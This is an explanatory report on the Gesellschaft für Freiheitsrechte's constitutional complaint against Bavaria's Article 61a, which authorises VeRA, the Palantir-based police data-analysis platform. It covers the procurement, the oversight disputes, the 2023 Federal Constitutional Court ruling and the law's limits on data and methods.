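# The GFF's constitutional challenge to VeRA, the Bavarian police's Palantir-based analysis system

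## The VeRA system and Bavaria's contract with Palantir

VeRA (Verfahrensübergreifende Recherche- und Analyseplattform, "cross-system search and analysis platform") is software the Bavarian police use to search and link their separate databases. It runs on Gotham, a product of the US company Palantir. In July 2025 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF) filed a constitutional complaint against Article 61a of the Bavarian Police Tasks Act, which authorises VeRA. The GFF believes the article lets the police secretly analyse data on masses of people who are not suspected of a crime. The Bavarian interior ministry says that the police need the platform to fight terrorism and serious crime, and that they follow the law strictly when using it.

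The GFF (Society for Civil Rights) is a Berlin organisation that brings strategic lawsuits over fundamental rights, choosing cases whose outcome will affect many more people than those who sue. Its earlier complaints led to the Federal Constitutional Court's ruling of 16 February 2023 on police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg. *Black box Palantir*, the GFF's page on the Bavarian case, mentions another complaint against the police law of North Rhine-Westphalia, where officers also use Gotham. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, supports the Bavarian complaint.

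### How a search works

Gotham combines records from databases that were not built to work together and shows how they are connected. Intelligence agencies and the military in the United States have long used it, according to DW's *German police expands use of Palantir surveillance software* (2025), and Hesse has run it since 2017 under the name hessenDATA. Without such a tool, officers have to query each system separately and compare the results by hand. Klaus Teufele of the Bavarian State Criminal Police Office complained to a Bundestag committee that this takes staff and time and that officers may miss connections, according to the *Wortprotokoll der 74. Sitzung* (2024).

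Two Green members of the Bavarian parliament, Adjei and Schulze (2022), in *Offene Fragen nach dem Zuschlag für neues Recherche- und Analysesystem*, asked the interior ministry which databases VeRA would join. The ministry named four for automatic querying:

- the case-processing records, which are the police's administrative files on every incident and also name witnesses, victims and people who file reports
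- the case-handling system that investigators use
- the Bavarian police's store of wanted notices
- internal police messages about the current security situation

Data from the dispatch system and the traffic-offence program can be added when a case requires it. Officers can also import material by hand, such as phone data from a mobile-network cell, extracts from seized devices or a report on internet research. From within VeRA, they can send individual queries to outside registers, including those for residents, foreigners, weapons and vehicles, but none of these is permanently connected to it.

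Police analysts set the rules by which the platform merges records, and the system logs every merge. An officer can then search all the merged records in a single query and see the results as a network of relationships. Someone who appears as a witness in one case file and in the phone data of another could show up as the link between the two cases.

Accounts differ on what else the software does. The ministry told Adjei and Schulze in 2022 that VeRA analyses nothing automatically, builds no profiles, offers no machine learning and draws no conclusions of its own. Simone Ruf of the GFF told the Bundestag committee that such software searches data for patterns and produces new knowledge about people that would otherwise stay hidden. Ruf was describing what the software could do, while the ministry was describing how Bavaria meant to run it. But the ministry also confirmed that it had bought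 the same Gotham software that Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia use, so the limits it described depend on how the police set up the system and what the law forbids them to do.

### The purchase

Bavaria bought the platform for other police forces as well as its own. In 2016 the German interior ministers agreed to develop shared police software only once and make it available to everyone. That agreement led to a federal modernisation programme, now called P20. In 2020 the council of a joint police IT fund decided that Bavaria should include a clause in its tender allowing others to use the platform. Teufele said that the federal programme had also asked Bavaria to provide for a federal version, the "Bundes-VeRA".

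The Bavarian police opened a Europe-wide tender in January 2021. Bidders needed, among other things, a product already in live use at a German security authority with at least 100 users. Thirteen firms applied, and ten dropped out for missing or insufficient references. In September 2021 the police asked the remaining three for binding offers. One declined, and another withdrew a few days after bidding because it could not yet meet several mandatory criteria. Palantir's German subsidiary, Palantir Technologies GmbH, was the only bidder left and won the contract in March 2022.

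Bavarian ministers have since said that only Palantir met the strict criteria. That was true by the end of the procedure, but three firms had passed the suitability test. The requirement for a reference in Germany also favoured companies that had already sold to a German authority.

The contract is worth about €5 million a year for five years, or about €25 million in total. This covers licences, system service, hardware and the introduction of the system. The ministry's own staff, outside lawyers and security measures cost extra. The contract runs until April 2027, and Bavaria may extend it up to four times, by one year each time.

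Other states can order from the same contract without running their own tender, and Baden-Württemberg did. In October 2024, its interior ministry instructed the police to base the order on the Bavarian agreement because every state may draw on it, according to a paper of the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, has called for nationwide use of the platform as an interim solution, according to heise online's *Federal Council calls for rapid deployment for the police*.

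### The federal government declines

In 2023 the federal interior minister, Nancy Faeser of the Social Democrats (SPD), decided against a federal version of VeRA (Bundes-VeRA) for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. The detectives' union BDK objected that P20 had already listed VeRA as a planned project. The opposition Christian Democrats introduced a motion to reverse the decision, and the Bundestag's interior committee heard experts on it on 22 April 2024.

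Ruf advised against a federal VeRA. She said neither federal force had a legal basis for it, so ministerial approval alone would not have made its use lawful. The 2023 ruling left room for a law providing that basis, but Ruf urged parliament not to pass one. She argued that police files hold a lot of data on uninvolved people, especially in case-processing records and mobile-network data, and that the software might wrongly mark some of them as suspects. Biases in police data would also carry over into the results, and because the analysis happens in secret, the people affected could hardly challenge it in court. Ruf said the only evidence of the software's efficiency to weigh against these concerns was anecdotal.

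The best of those accounts came from Roland Wagner, vice-president of the Hessian state police. In November 2017 the police in northern Hesse learned of a 17-year-old in Eschwege who sympathised with the Islamic State. They seized 25 social media accounts containing the equivalent of about 100,000 printed pages. Using hessenDATA, five investigators and two interpreters found the relevant passages in three days, and a search then turned up explosives and a video claiming responsibility for an attack. The case is a good argument for fast analysis software but a weaker one for VeRA's most contested function, since the officers were sorting one suspect's own accounts and the result did not depend on joining files about witnesses and victims. Because the police select these success stories, they also do not show how often the tool helps.

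DW reported that by August 2025 Faeser's successor, Alexander Dobrindt of Bavaria's governing party, the CSU, had refused to rule out buying Palantir software for the federal police forces.

### The source-code review

Bavaria promised an outside check of the software before using it, and gave the job to the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology, a German research institute. The institute examined the source code for hidden access points and malicious functions. According to Wagner's written statement to the Bundestag, it found no weaknesses that would let data flow out past the access restrictions or let outsiders in.

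That finding concerns the security of the version the institute saw. Adjei and Schulze had asked whether a full review would follow every update. The ministry answered that the contract allowed it to have the code checked at regular intervals, and that further examinations would depend on the first result. They had also asked how anyone would know whether the program running on police computers matched the code under review. The ministry left the reviewers to determine how far they could test the installed software in a laboratory. Christine Skropke of secunet, a German security firm that wants such contracts to go to domestic manufacturers, told the Bundestag committee that a single check is not enough to establish trust.

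A code review of this kind also does not assess whether the police may lawfully link two files or whether the link is correct. The interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, went further than the reported result when he said in a press release that the institute had proved that data protection was comprehensively safeguarded (Bayerische Staatsregierung, *Herrmann*, 2025).

As further safeguards, the platform runs in the state police's own data centre without an internet connection, and Palantir's staff work on it only on police premises, after a security check and with an escort. A "no-spy clause" in the contract lets Bavaria terminate it immediately if the company passes data on. However, according to DW's summary, the broadcaster MDR reported that Palantir had received unlimited access to the Bavarian police's data files in order to merge the systems, which is hard to reconcile with the promise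 of access only to the necessary extent.

### The trial with real data

On the day of the 2023 ruling, Euro Security reported, Herrmann promised that the police would "only use VeRA when the Bavarian Parliament has passed a corresponding legal regulation". The following month, the State Criminal Police Office began loading real people's data into the system. About seventeen months after that, on 1 August 2024, Article 61a came into force.

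The public learned of this on 30 November 2023 from the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk. Members of the Bavarian parliament, the Landtag, demanded explanations within days. In *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 05.12.2023*, the ministry told Arnold (2023) that it had approved the project plan by letter on 14 November 2022 and that testing had begun that month without real data. Once the source-code review was complete in March 2023, the project team added real records.

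The GFF says that the police used the software for at least a year without any legal basis. The state disputes both the use and the lack of a legal basis. It told Adjei (2023), in *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 05.12.2023*, that the team only checked whether the system worked, that nobody outside the project group had access, and that nobody conducted any investigations. It argued that the general provisions of the Bavarian Data Protection Act were enough for such a test, and that the Police Tasks Act did not need a specific article to cover it. It added in its answer to Siekmann (2024), in *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 30.01.2024*, that the team was not running searches or analyses of personal data across the source systems at that stage.

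If the ministry's description is right, "use" is a strong word for what happened, and Herrmann kept his promise on a narrow reading. The GFF's argument about the legal basis does not depend on whether the trial counts as "use". Copying files about witnesses and victims into a new system is processing of their data, even if no officer ever searches for them, and it needs a justification. The main disagreement is whether general data protection law can justify a test on this scale. In its resolution of 13 March, *Bericht zum Testbetrieb der „Verfahrensübergreifenden Recherche- und Analyseplattform“* (2024), the Bayerischer Landtag called on the government to report on the trial. The Free Voters, who govern Bavaria with the CSU, asked in a motion whether anonymised or pseudonymised data would be enough, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *VeRA*.

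Accounts also conflict on what Thomas Petri, the Bavarian data protection commissioner, knew. The ministry says that the president of the State Criminal Police Office told him about the real data in person on 16 March 2023 and offered him the documents. According to the ministry, Petri saw no need for them then and asked for them only on 24 November 2023. In heise online's *Police Data Analysis*, critics say that nobody informed Petri and that he "only learned about it from the press". The ministry dates his request six days before the broadcast, but journalists could already have approached him.

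The GFF also says that Bavaria created a legal framework only after data protection officials complained. Petri had certainly been pressing the issue, and the *34. Tätigkeitsbericht* of the Bayerische Landesbeauftragte für den Datenschutz, his report for 2024, describes a lengthy exchange with the ministry before he received the draft law in November 2023. But Herrmann had announced a law in February 2023, before the first real record was entered into the system, so the dispute over the trial cannot have prompted it.

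### How often the police use it

VeRA went live on 25 December 2024 after a pilot phase. According to heise online's *Palantir*, the police used it almost a hundred times between September 2024 and mid-May 2025, or roughly three times a week. One occasion was the September 2024 attack on the Israeli consulate in Munich. A police union official said the analysis helped officers trace movements and take control of the situation quickly.

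The police also used VeRA for property crimes. This doesn't fit well with Herrmann's description of it as a tool against terrorism and the most serious crimes, though property crimes range from single thefts to burglaries by gangs. A hundred uses is a small number for a large police force, but it counts searches, not the people affected by them, and every search runs across merged files that include people who have nothing to do with the case.

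### Dependence on Palantir

Critics of the contract fear that Bavaria will not get out of it. Constanze Kurz of the Chaos Computer Club expects the police to depend for years on software that Palantir deliberately keeps opaque. Franziska Görlitz, a lawyer at the GFF, told heise online that interim solutions quickly become permanent. Once an authority has paid for a tool, she asked, "how much incentive is there to develop your own?" Prices could also rise once a customer has no alternative. In *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* (2026), Ulrich Kelber, the former federal data protection commissioner, sees power shifting both from citizens to the state and from the state to private companies, in the worst case companies outside Europe. He wants open systems that independent bodies can inspect and that are subject only to European law.

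The Bavarian ministry has justified its dependence on Palantir by the lack of European alternatives. In 2022 it told Adjei and Schulze that digital sovereignty is possible only where German or European firms can deliver what a tender demands, and in April 2025 Herrmann said there was "no competitive alternative" on the European market. German industry disagreed. A year earlier, Skropke had told the Bundestag committee that a group of German companies could build such a platform in six to twelve months, given start-up funding. That offer is of little use, though, to a police force that wants a working product now.

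In November 2026, after a Europe-wide tender, North Rhine-Westphalia chose Lens, a program from the Munich company Celonis, and ended its work with Palantir. Its interior ministry said the new supplier was cheaper. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reported that Bavaria is staying with Palantir for now. The Bavarian ministry still aims for independence in the long term, but says it cannot do without VeRA until a sovereign solution is possible in Bavaria too. In September it had said that a one-year extension seemed necessary.

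Herrmann's 2025 statement therefore no longer describes the market accurately. Winning a tender does not show that software works in daily policing, and Bavaria can reasonably want to see Lens running and plan a migration before it switches off a system its officers rely on. That would explain a one-year extension. If the state uses all four extensions, however, Palantir will stay until April 2031, and Görlitz's question about incentives will be much harder to answer. A move to Celonis would address fears about American access and pricing, but it would not settle the constitutional complaint, because Article 61a would still determine whose records the police may link and on what grounds.

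## The 2023 ruling and the Bavarian law written to meet it

Bavaria wrote Article 61a to satisfy the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment on laws in Hesse and Hamburg. Hesse passed its provision in 2018 for the Gotham platform it was already running. Hamburg copied most of the wording a year later but never used its power. Both provisions let the police analyse stored data automatically to avert a danger to certain legal interests (the things a law protects, such as life or property) or, as a precaution, to prevent serious offences before any particular danger had arisen. The Hessian interior ministry told the court that 2,099 people had access to the platform and that the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. About 12,000 of those fell under the precautionary power.

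In its ruling *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court reviewed only that precautionary power. It dismissed the other objections as inadmissible because the complainants had not sufficiently shown that their rights could have been violated. The court therefore did not decide whether the two laws protected the right legal interests in cases of danger, respected purpose limitation, or provided enough transparency and legal protection. The Bavarian complaint raises several of these questions again.

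### Why linking data needs its own justification

The right at issue is informational self-determination, the constitutional right to decide whether and how one's personal data is disclosed and used. The court held that an automated analysis interferes with this right for everyone whose personal data it uses, including people the police are not looking for.

Part of the reason is purpose limitation. A law that lets the police collect data also fixes what they may use it for. The authority that collected the data may later use it as a lead for the same task and to protect the same legal interests. Any other use needs a separate legal basis. For data from intrusive surveillance, the court asks whether the constitution would allow the police to collect it again for the new purpose by equally intrusive means. The rule is stricter for data from bugged homes and secret remote searches of computers,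 which the police may reuse only if there is an acute danger or at least a sufficiently identifiable one.

But the court found that purpose limitation might not be enough on its own. Judges developed that principle when officers compared files by hand, which limited how many they could check. The police use analysis software to overcome that limit, and the court accepted this as a legitimate aim. However, linked records can reveal things that no single record contains, such as a profile of someone's movements, habits and relationships. They can also cast suspicion on people who have done nothing to attract it. The court therefore treats the analysis as an interference separate from the original collection.

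### The sliding scale

The more severe the interference, the stricter the conditions must be. The court said severity depends mainly on the data and the method of analysis.

A legislature can reduce the interference by limiting the data. For example, it can restrict an analysis to records that the state's own police collected, or to people suspected of serious offences and their close contacts. It can exclude biometric data, social network material or data obtained through especially intrusive surveillance. It can also require officers to add files by hand for each analysis instead of connecting whole databases.

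The method that interferes least is a simple comparison, in which an officer enters a person's details and the system looks for the same details in stored records. The interference grows as the software takes more steps without a human prompt, and grows further if the software looks for statistical anomalies without starting from a known fact or person. The court was most concerned about software that rates how dangerous someone is, and about self-learning systems whose results become hard to trace. If nobody can retrace a result, the person affected can't correct it and a data protection officer can't check it.

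The court then matched conditions to the weight:

- A serious interference requires both a sufficiently identifiable danger and a particularly weighty legal interest.
- For a less serious interference, one of the two is enough. The police may act on an identifiable danger to an interest of at least considerable weight, or below that threshold to protect a particularly weighty interest.
- If the law limits data and methods so tightly that the police learn no more than they could have found out by hand, only faster, purpose limitation alone may be enough.

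Particularly weighty interests include life, limb and liberty, and the existence or security of the Federation or a state. Infrastructure that is vital for society has comparable weight. An identifiable danger (*konkretisierte Gefahr*) must rest on specific facts about the case, not just general experience. The facts must show what kind of incident may occur and that it will occur within a foreseeable time, though the police do not have to foresee exactly how the harm will come about. The facts must also point to particular people about whom the police know enough to aim the measure mostly at them.

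A state qualifies for the less strict conditions only if its parliament writes the basic limits on data and methods into the statute; a promise of restraint is not enough. Parliament may leave technical details to the authorities, who must then document and publish their rules. The court assessed the Hessian and Hamburg powers by what the law permitted, regardless of what the police intended or what the software could do at the time. By that standard, the Bavarian ministry's 2022 assurance that VeRA would build no profiles counts only as far as Article 61a makes it binding.

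The judges left open whether a law that already requires an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest must also limit the data and methods, a question that matters a lot for Bavaria.

### What happened to the Hamburg and Hessian laws

Both laws placed almost no limits on the data or methods the police could use. In the court's view, this let the police create comprehensive profiles "with a single click", so the strict conditions applied. The laws fell well short of those conditions because they required only a "justified individual case" and the aim of preventing an offence on a long list in the Code of Criminal Procedure.

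The Hessian police had adopted a narrower practice, running a precautionary analysis only if they suspected that someone had already committed a listed offence and expected similar ones to follow. *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, explains that this was still not enough because the practice did not aim at an identifiable danger. The list also included offences that consist only of preparing a crime, when the harm may still be far off.

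The court declared Hamburg's precautionary power void. It declared the Hessian one incompatible with the constitution but let it continue until 30 September 2023 at the latest, because the police there relied on it. During that time, officers could use the power only if they suspected that someone had committed a particularly serious offence and expected similar offences that would endanger life and limb or the security of the state. They had to explain in writing why the data was suitable, and they could not use information from phone taps, undercover investigators or similarly intrusive measures. The court said these conditions did not determine the content of the new law. The powers to analyse data in cases of danger stayed in force in both states.

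Hesse has since rewritten its provision. A constitutional complaint against the new version had already been filed by July 2025, according to *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (Moini, 2025), the GFF's complaint against the Bavarian law.

### How Bavaria passed Article 61a

According to Zöller's *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Staatsregierung* (2024), the Bavarian interior ministry first thought it could base VeRA on the police law's general clause, which covers measures that no other article regulates. The 2023 ruling made that position untenable.

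The government's bill is dated 9 April 2024. When the Landtag first debated it on 25 April, Herrmann called the legal basis for VeRA its main focus, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Herrmann zur heutigen Landtagsbehandlung* (2024). The bill also changed unrelated police powers, including access to other operators' video cameras. The Landtag referred it to the committee for internal security.

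Mark Zöller, a professor of criminal law at the University of Munich, assessed the bill for the committee's expert hearing in May. He acknowledged that it contained some limits but thought it used far too few of the options the court had described. In his view, Article 61a would most likely not survive review by the Federal Constitutional Court. He also doubted whether any law could constitutionally authorise everything VeRA can do.

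The Landtag passed the article in July 2024 almost as the government had drafted it, but one change extended a safeguard. Under the bill, the rule that the system may display only results matching the search terms covered only the two powers with less strict conditions. The final version applies it to all three powers. The amending law is dated 23 July.

### The three powers

Under Freistaat Bayern's *Art. 61a Besondere technische Mittel zur anlassbezogenen Zusammenführung von Daten*, the police may automatically merge personal data from their own separate systems to gain new insights. They may then process further personal data in connection with the result, provided they collected that further data lawfully.

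Two of the three powers require a danger or an "impending danger" (*drohende Gefahr*). Impending danger is a Bavarian threshold, defined in Article 11a of the same act, that lets the police act before a concrete danger exists.

| Power | Trigger | Interests protected | Databases open to automatic access | Data excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | A danger or impending danger | Life, limb or liberty; the existence or security of the Federation or a state; critical infrastructure and other facilities of direct importance to the community | All of the police's own automated systems | None completely; data from bugged homes only in an acute danger |
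| Paragraph 2 no. 1 | Factual indications that further similar offences will follow within a foreseeable period | No separate list; the aim is to prevent particularly serious offences listed in section 100b(2) of the Code of Criminal Procedure | Four groups of systems named in paragraph 3 | No automated processing of DNA profiles, finger or palm prints, audio or video files, or data from bugged homes or secret access to computers |
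| Paragraph 2 no. 2 | A danger or impending danger | Health; sexual self-determination; property threatened by professional or gang crime that could seriously disturb the public peace; cultural assets of at least supra-regional importance | The same four groups | The same data |

The categories are broader than they may look. The explanatory memorandum to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Gesetzentwurf der Staatsregierung zur Änderung des Polizeiaufgabengesetzes und weiterer Rechtsvorschriften* (2024) lists schools, medical centres and server centres among the facilities that paragraph 1 protects, and gives burglary gangs and organised fraud as examples of the property crime in paragraph 2. Paragraph 2 therefore gives the police a legal basis for using VeRA in at least some property cases.

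The four groups in paragraph 3 are also large. They include all the databases that the ministry named in 2022, among them the case-processing records, and add descriptions of people, notes on detention, an index of criminal files and official email. The government wants to limit the email to shared mailboxes relevant to investigations. The groups also open dispatch and deployment records to automatic access. These records can include police checks and suspicious observations that officers entered nowhere else.

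The government also listed systems that paragraph 3 excludes from automatic access, including the archive of complete criminal files, the evidence management system, body-camera footage and the database of telephone connection and subscriber data. Staff can still add individual items of connection data by hand after checking that they are relevant.

For analyses under paragraph 2, the head of the State Criminal Police Office or of a regional police headquarters must give the order. They can delegate this to senior officers. Paragraph 1 has no such requirement.

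### The safeguards in paragraphs 4 and 5

Paragraph 4 applies to all three powers. The police must specially select and train the staff who run analyses and give them access only to the data they need. They must document that the legal conditions are met in each case and log how they carry out the analysis. The government expects officers to give reasons in their own words and pass a security check. It says showing only matching results also rules out search suggestions from the software. Zöller thought the access rule would have little effect because it sets no maximum number of users.

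Paragraph 5 bars the software from making automated decisions as defined in the EU directive on data protection in policing, meaning decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have adverse legal effects on someone or significantly affect them. It also bars the police from using self-learning systems and from directly and automatically matching personal data from openly accessible networks such as social media. They can still import such data manually.

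The court had demanded an explicit ban on self-learning systems in any law that permits analysis before an identifiable danger exists. Paragraph 5 contains such a ban, although the GFF disputes how much it excludes in practice.

### How the government thinks the law complies

The government designed the two paragraphs for interferences that differ in seriousness by the court's standards. Paragraph 1 sets the strict conditions the court requires for a serious interference. There must be concrete indications of a danger, in the individual case, to one of a short list of weighty interests. In return, the police can use almost all their data.

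Paragraph 2 sets lower conditions but lets the police analyse less data, and each of its powers relaxes a different condition. No. 1 doesn't require an identifiable danger but is meant to prevent only particularly serious offences. No. 2 still requires a danger but protects less weighty interests, such as property. This follows the court's rule that one of the two conditions is enough when the interference is less serious. According to the Bavarian government, that rule applies because paragraph 2 covers fewer databases, excludes some data and restricts the methods of analysis.

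The government also argued that the matching itself is less intrusive than critics think. The software compares records within seconds and neither stores nor displays people who do not match. The court had said that this makes the interference less serious. The government also suggested that an automated search can sometimes be less intrusive than reading files by hand, because the officer sees only relevant results. That argument is fair for people whose records do not match, but much less convincing for someone who matches because of an innocent connection, and the risk to such people was one of the court's main concerns.

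The law's structure follows the ruling closely, but whether it complies depends on two assumptions that the complainants reject. The first is that Bavaria's "impending danger" is as strict a standard as the court's "identifiable danger". The government treats the two as the same in the memorandum, where it writes of an identifiable danger and adds "impending" in brackets. The second is that the limits in paragraph 2 substantially reduce the weight of interference. It is also uncertain whether paragraph 1 complies, because the court never decided whether strict conditions can make up for the use of nearly unlimited data.

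The government's support for paragraph 2 no. 1 is also weaker than it appears. The government pointed out that the court had used the same list of particularly serious offences in its transitional rule for Hesse. However, the Bavarian provision omits that rule's further requirement that the expected offences endanger life and limb or the security of the state.

### A witness to a road accident

An invented case shows how the three powers differ. A woman in Augsburg sees two cars collide and gives a statement. The police enter her name, address and phone number in a case-processing record and know nothing else about her. Months later, they run a VeRA search on one of the drivers for an unrelated reason.

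The accident record can enter the analysis automatically under all three powers. Paragraph 1 covers every police system of this kind, and paragraph 3 expressly includes case-processing systems for both powers in paragraph 2. The rule about displaying only matches would not necessarily protect her, because the driver's name matches the record and could bring it up with her details in it.

Suppose the police have also seized the driver's phone, which contains her number because the two spoke after the accident. Under paragraph 1, an analyst can add an extract from the phone to the merged results. The government says so in the memorandum, and Moini reads the article the same way. Paragraph 2 does not allow automatic access to the evidence management system. But paragraph 3 restricts only automatic access, so its wording seems to let an analyst add her contact entry or a text message by hand.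 The software could not process a voice message or a video from the phone, or anything the police had obtained by secretly accessing the phone remotely.

The analysis can also include wiretap data. If the police had tapped the driver's phone and recorded a call with the witness, paragraph 1 would not exclude the call. Paragraph 2 bars automated processing of the audio file, but not of a written transcript. Zöller noted that the article does not exclude phone surveillance data and that police files contain transcripts of intercepted calls. A transcript in the detectives' case-handling system could therefore enter the analysis automatically under either power in paragraph 2, while staff would have to add the connection data by hand.

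The rules on purpose limitation still apply to all of this material. If the wiretap came from a criminal investigation, the police would also have to meet the conditions in the Code of Criminal Procedure for using it to avert a danger. Even so, the three powers differ less for this witness than they may appear to in the table. The stricter limits in paragraph 2 would exclude a recording of her voice, but not her name, her phone number or a transcript of what she said.

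## Whose data and which methods the complaint attacks

The witness in Augsburg would probably never find out that an analysis had included her statement. The Bavarian police must notify people about many kinds of secret surveillance, but not about analyses under Article 61a, so hardly anyone can go to court over a particular VeRA search. The GFF has therefore challenged the article itself in a constitutional complaint, by which people ask the Federal Constitutional Court to review a violation of their fundamental rights.

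The GFF's lawyer Bijan Moini represents the eight complainants. The published version of the complaint, which is dated 22 July 2025, omits their names. All eight, including a journalist and a lawyer, are active in politics or in the fan scene and have often been the target of police measures. They rely mainly on the right to informational self-determination. Because an analysis can draw on data from wiretaps, secret computer searches and bugged homes, they also invoke the secrecy of telecommunications, the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems, and the inviolability of the home. They base their objections to the oversight of VeRA on the guarantee of effective legal protection.

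### Suing over a search nobody hears about

A constitutional complaint is admissible only if the law it challenges affects the complainants personally, at present and directly. Usually a police power affects nobody directly until an officer uses it. The court makes an exception for secret surveillance, because people who never learn of a measure can't challenge it. Complainants then need only show that the law is likely to affect their rights, without having to accuse themselves of an offence.

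Moini argues that the eight could easily become targets, given their history with the police. An analysis could also affect them without targeting them, since it interferes with the rights of everyone whose data it uses. For example, the police might seize an acquaintance's phone and import its contents. The lawyer's number could be in a client's contact list without being marked as professional, so the rules protecting professional secrets would not reliably keep it out. Some complainants can also show that the police already hold records on them in databases open to all three powers. The police usually have to review such records on adults after ten years, but a review does not necessarily lead to deletion.

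These points matter because the court dismissed several objections in 2023 for lacking detail on this question. The objection based on existing records is probably the safest, because the judges don't have to guess what the police might do next.

People must challenge a statute within a year of its entry into force. For Article 61a, that period ended on 31 July 2025, nine days after the date on the complaint. Complainants must also normally try the lower courts first. Moini argues that this would be pointless here because an administrative court would reject a preventive lawsuit unless the plaintiffs could name a specific police operation, and they would rarely learn of one even afterwards. Moini also argues that the remaining questions are purely constitutional, so a lower court's findings would not help answer them.

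### Why the wording matters so much

The judges have no individual search before them, so they will assess what Article 61a permits, as they did with the Hessian and Hamburg laws. The GFF therefore does not have to prove that VeRA has ever profiled anyone.

Vague laws usually become clearer as people sue and courts interpret them, but that seldom happens with secret measures, so parliament has to write the limits precisely from the start. Article 61a also does not require the authorities to publish more detailed rules, and information requests to the interior ministry and the State Criminal Police Office in May 2025 did not reveal whether internal rules existed.

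It therefore matters where the state wrote down each limit. According to Moini, several appear only in the explanatory memorandum to the bill:

| Limit | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| The system shows only results that match the search terms | Article 61a, paragraph 4 |
| No self-learning systems | Article 61a, paragraph 5 |
| No harmful decisions based solely on automated processing | Article 61a, paragraph 5 |
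| Officers, not software, evaluate the facts | Memorandum only |
| No automatically repeated rounds of comparison with further databases | Memorandum only |
| Email only from shared mailboxes relevant to investigations | Memorandum only |
| Telephone connection data only item by item, after a relevance check | Memorandum only |
| Merging does not extend storage periods | Memorandum only |

German courts consult such memoranda when they interpret a law, so the lower rows still matter. But Moini points to case law under which a court may be able to interpret a provision and still find it too unclear for the people it affects. Limits found only in the memorandum may therefore do little to reduce the weight of interference. Bavaria could have avoided this problem by moving a few sentences from the memorandum into the article.

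### Nearly 39 million entries

The GFF's best evidence on the data comes from Petri, the Bavarian data protection commissioner. On 30 August 2022 the case-processing records held 38,659,637 person entries in 21,849,507 cases. That is nearly three entries for each of Bavaria's about 13 million inhabitants, though one person can appear many times and some of the people recorded live elsewhere. Most of the entries were for people such as witnesses and victims, whom the police neither suspected of an offence nor subjected to any measure.

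These records are meant to keep paperwork in order and easy to find. Many date from before anyone had established what happened, so, Moini says, the police do not normally use them in investigations. Petri added that the police could enlarge the collection almost at will by documenting more of their work. DW quoted the GFF's Görlitz as saying that the software could draw police attention to anyone who "happens to be at the wrong place at the wrong time".

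Paragraph 1 allows the analysis to draw on this collection and every other automated system the police run. It contains no closed list of systems, so it would also cover any created later. To create one, the police need the ministry's consent and a data protection impact assessment, on which Petri may comment but not decide. The data can come from wiretaps, undercover officers, paid informants, number-plate readers and secret searches of computers, and, when there is an acute danger, from bugged homes.

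Officers may also add data "in connection with" the merged result. The government describes this as adding individual pieces of information for one investigation, but Article 61a sets no maximum. Moini thinks an officer could use the clause to connect whole outside databases, including those of other police forces, for the length of a case. The federal data protection commissioner told the court before the 2023 ruling that one delivery of data from a single mobile-network cell contains about 100,000 records. Article 61a also does not specify whether the police must delete imported data when the case ends, so the data could remain available for later searches.

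The amount of data matters under paragraph 1 mainly because the court left open whether a law with strict conditions must also limit the data. Under paragraph 2, the state's argument for less strict conditions depends partly on the data limits.

Moini accepts that those limits reduce the interference but thinks the reduction is small:

- Paragraph 3 names types of system rather than individual databases, so the police can add new ones of the same type.
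- It includes dispatch records, which, according to Petri, the police often use at demonstrations. Moini fears that this could discourage people from taking part.
- Paragraph 2 excludes fingerprints, DNA profiles, audio and video, but not photographs, which matter more as the police gain powers to compare faces.
- Like wiretap data, material from undercover officers, informants and long-term observation stays in.

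The exclusions the government relies on protect suspects and those close to them from some very intrusive uses. They protect bystanders much less, because most bystanders are in the case-processing records, which all three powers include. The GFF has the better argument on this point, and that argument does not depend on any assumption about what Palantir's software can do.

### Purpose limitation without labels

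Article 61a leaves the main Bavarian rules on purpose limitation in force, but the GFF objects that the police have no reliable way to apply them to millions of merged records.

An analyst who finds a transcript of a conversation has to apply a stricter test if it came from a wiretap than if it came from an ordinary interview. Without a label, the source may not be obvious, and nobody can research the origin of every record by hand. The court therefore regarded labelling as important for putting purpose limitation into practice.

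Article 48(5) of the Police Tasks Act requires labels for data from particularly intrusive measures. Moini objects that Article 61a names several neighbouring rules that continue to apply but omits this one, so a reader could conclude that the labelling rule does not apply to VeRA. Moini also points out that a transitional provision suspends the labelling duty until 25 May 2028.

The argument that Article 61a omits the duty to label data is not very strong. The duty covers data from certain measures wherever the police later use it, so Article 61a did not necessarily have to repeat it. The suspension of that duty is much harder for Bavaria to explain, because the state has authorised merging its databases almost four years before the police must label the most sensitive data in them. Some systems may already record where data came from, but the law does not yet guarantee that they do.

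Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in a 2026 article, which Mühlhoff summarises in *A New Operating System of the State*, that private analysis platforms influence which information officials see, and that purpose limitation can gradually erode when the state depends on these platforms. That concern is about Palantir's role in government generally, whereas the missing labels would be a problem with any supplier.

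### Is the merged database itself an interference?

The GFF also objects that Article 61a does not clearly prevent the police from keeping the merged data permanently available. Doing so would mean processing the records of millions of people before any danger exists. The article's conditions would then apply only to who may search the database, so the police could maintain it without meeting them.

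Moini cites the federal data protection commissioner, who made this objection to an earlier federal bill, arguing that a permanent database for analysis would be an extremely serious interference going beyond the merging of data for a case. The Humanistische Union's *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zu den Gesetzentwürfen zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit*, a statement by a German civil rights organisation on another federal draft, gives the technical reason: to analyse all of its data automatically, the Federal Criminal Police Office would need to prepare it in a common format, independently of any case. The Chaos Computer Club similarly said that the Hessian system merges data permanently and builds its own new database as a basis for searches.

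None of these statements describes how VeRA stores data. The heading of Article 61a supports the state's position, since it refers to merging data for a specific occasion, and the government says that merging does not affect storage or deletion in the source systems. But nothing in the article requires the police to separate the data again after a search. During the trial, the police also loaded real records without conducting any investigation, so the merged data was not tied to a case, at least at that stage. The court could settle much of this by interpreting the article as requiring the police to merge data case by case. If VeRA cannot work that way, Bavaria would need a separate justification for the permanent database.

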